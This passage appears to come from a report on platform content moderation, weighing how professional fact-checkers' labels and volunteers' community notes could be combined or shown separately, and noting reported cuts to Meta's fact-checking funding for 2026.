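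A platform could combine fact-checkers and volunteer notes in several ways. The European network suggested to the Board a "fast lane" in which certified fact-checkers' notes would appear without waiting for ratings, or their votes would count for more. Fact-checkers could also approve one another's notes. For claims they had already checked, this would be much faster than the precedent rule, and matching software could apply the result to copies. But users who distrust fact-checkers might then stop trusting notes, which owe much of their credibility to approval from people who disagree with one another.

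Showing fact-checkers' labels and volunteers' notes separately avoids that problem. A fact-checker's label could appear first and be applied to exact copies, while volunteers added notes on opinions, politicians' posts and claims that fact-checkers had not reached. If volunteers later approved a note on the same post, readers would see both judgments and who had made each one. This would require platforms to keep paying fact-checkers, and the Board cites media reports that Meta renewed its contracts outside the United States for 2026 with less funding.
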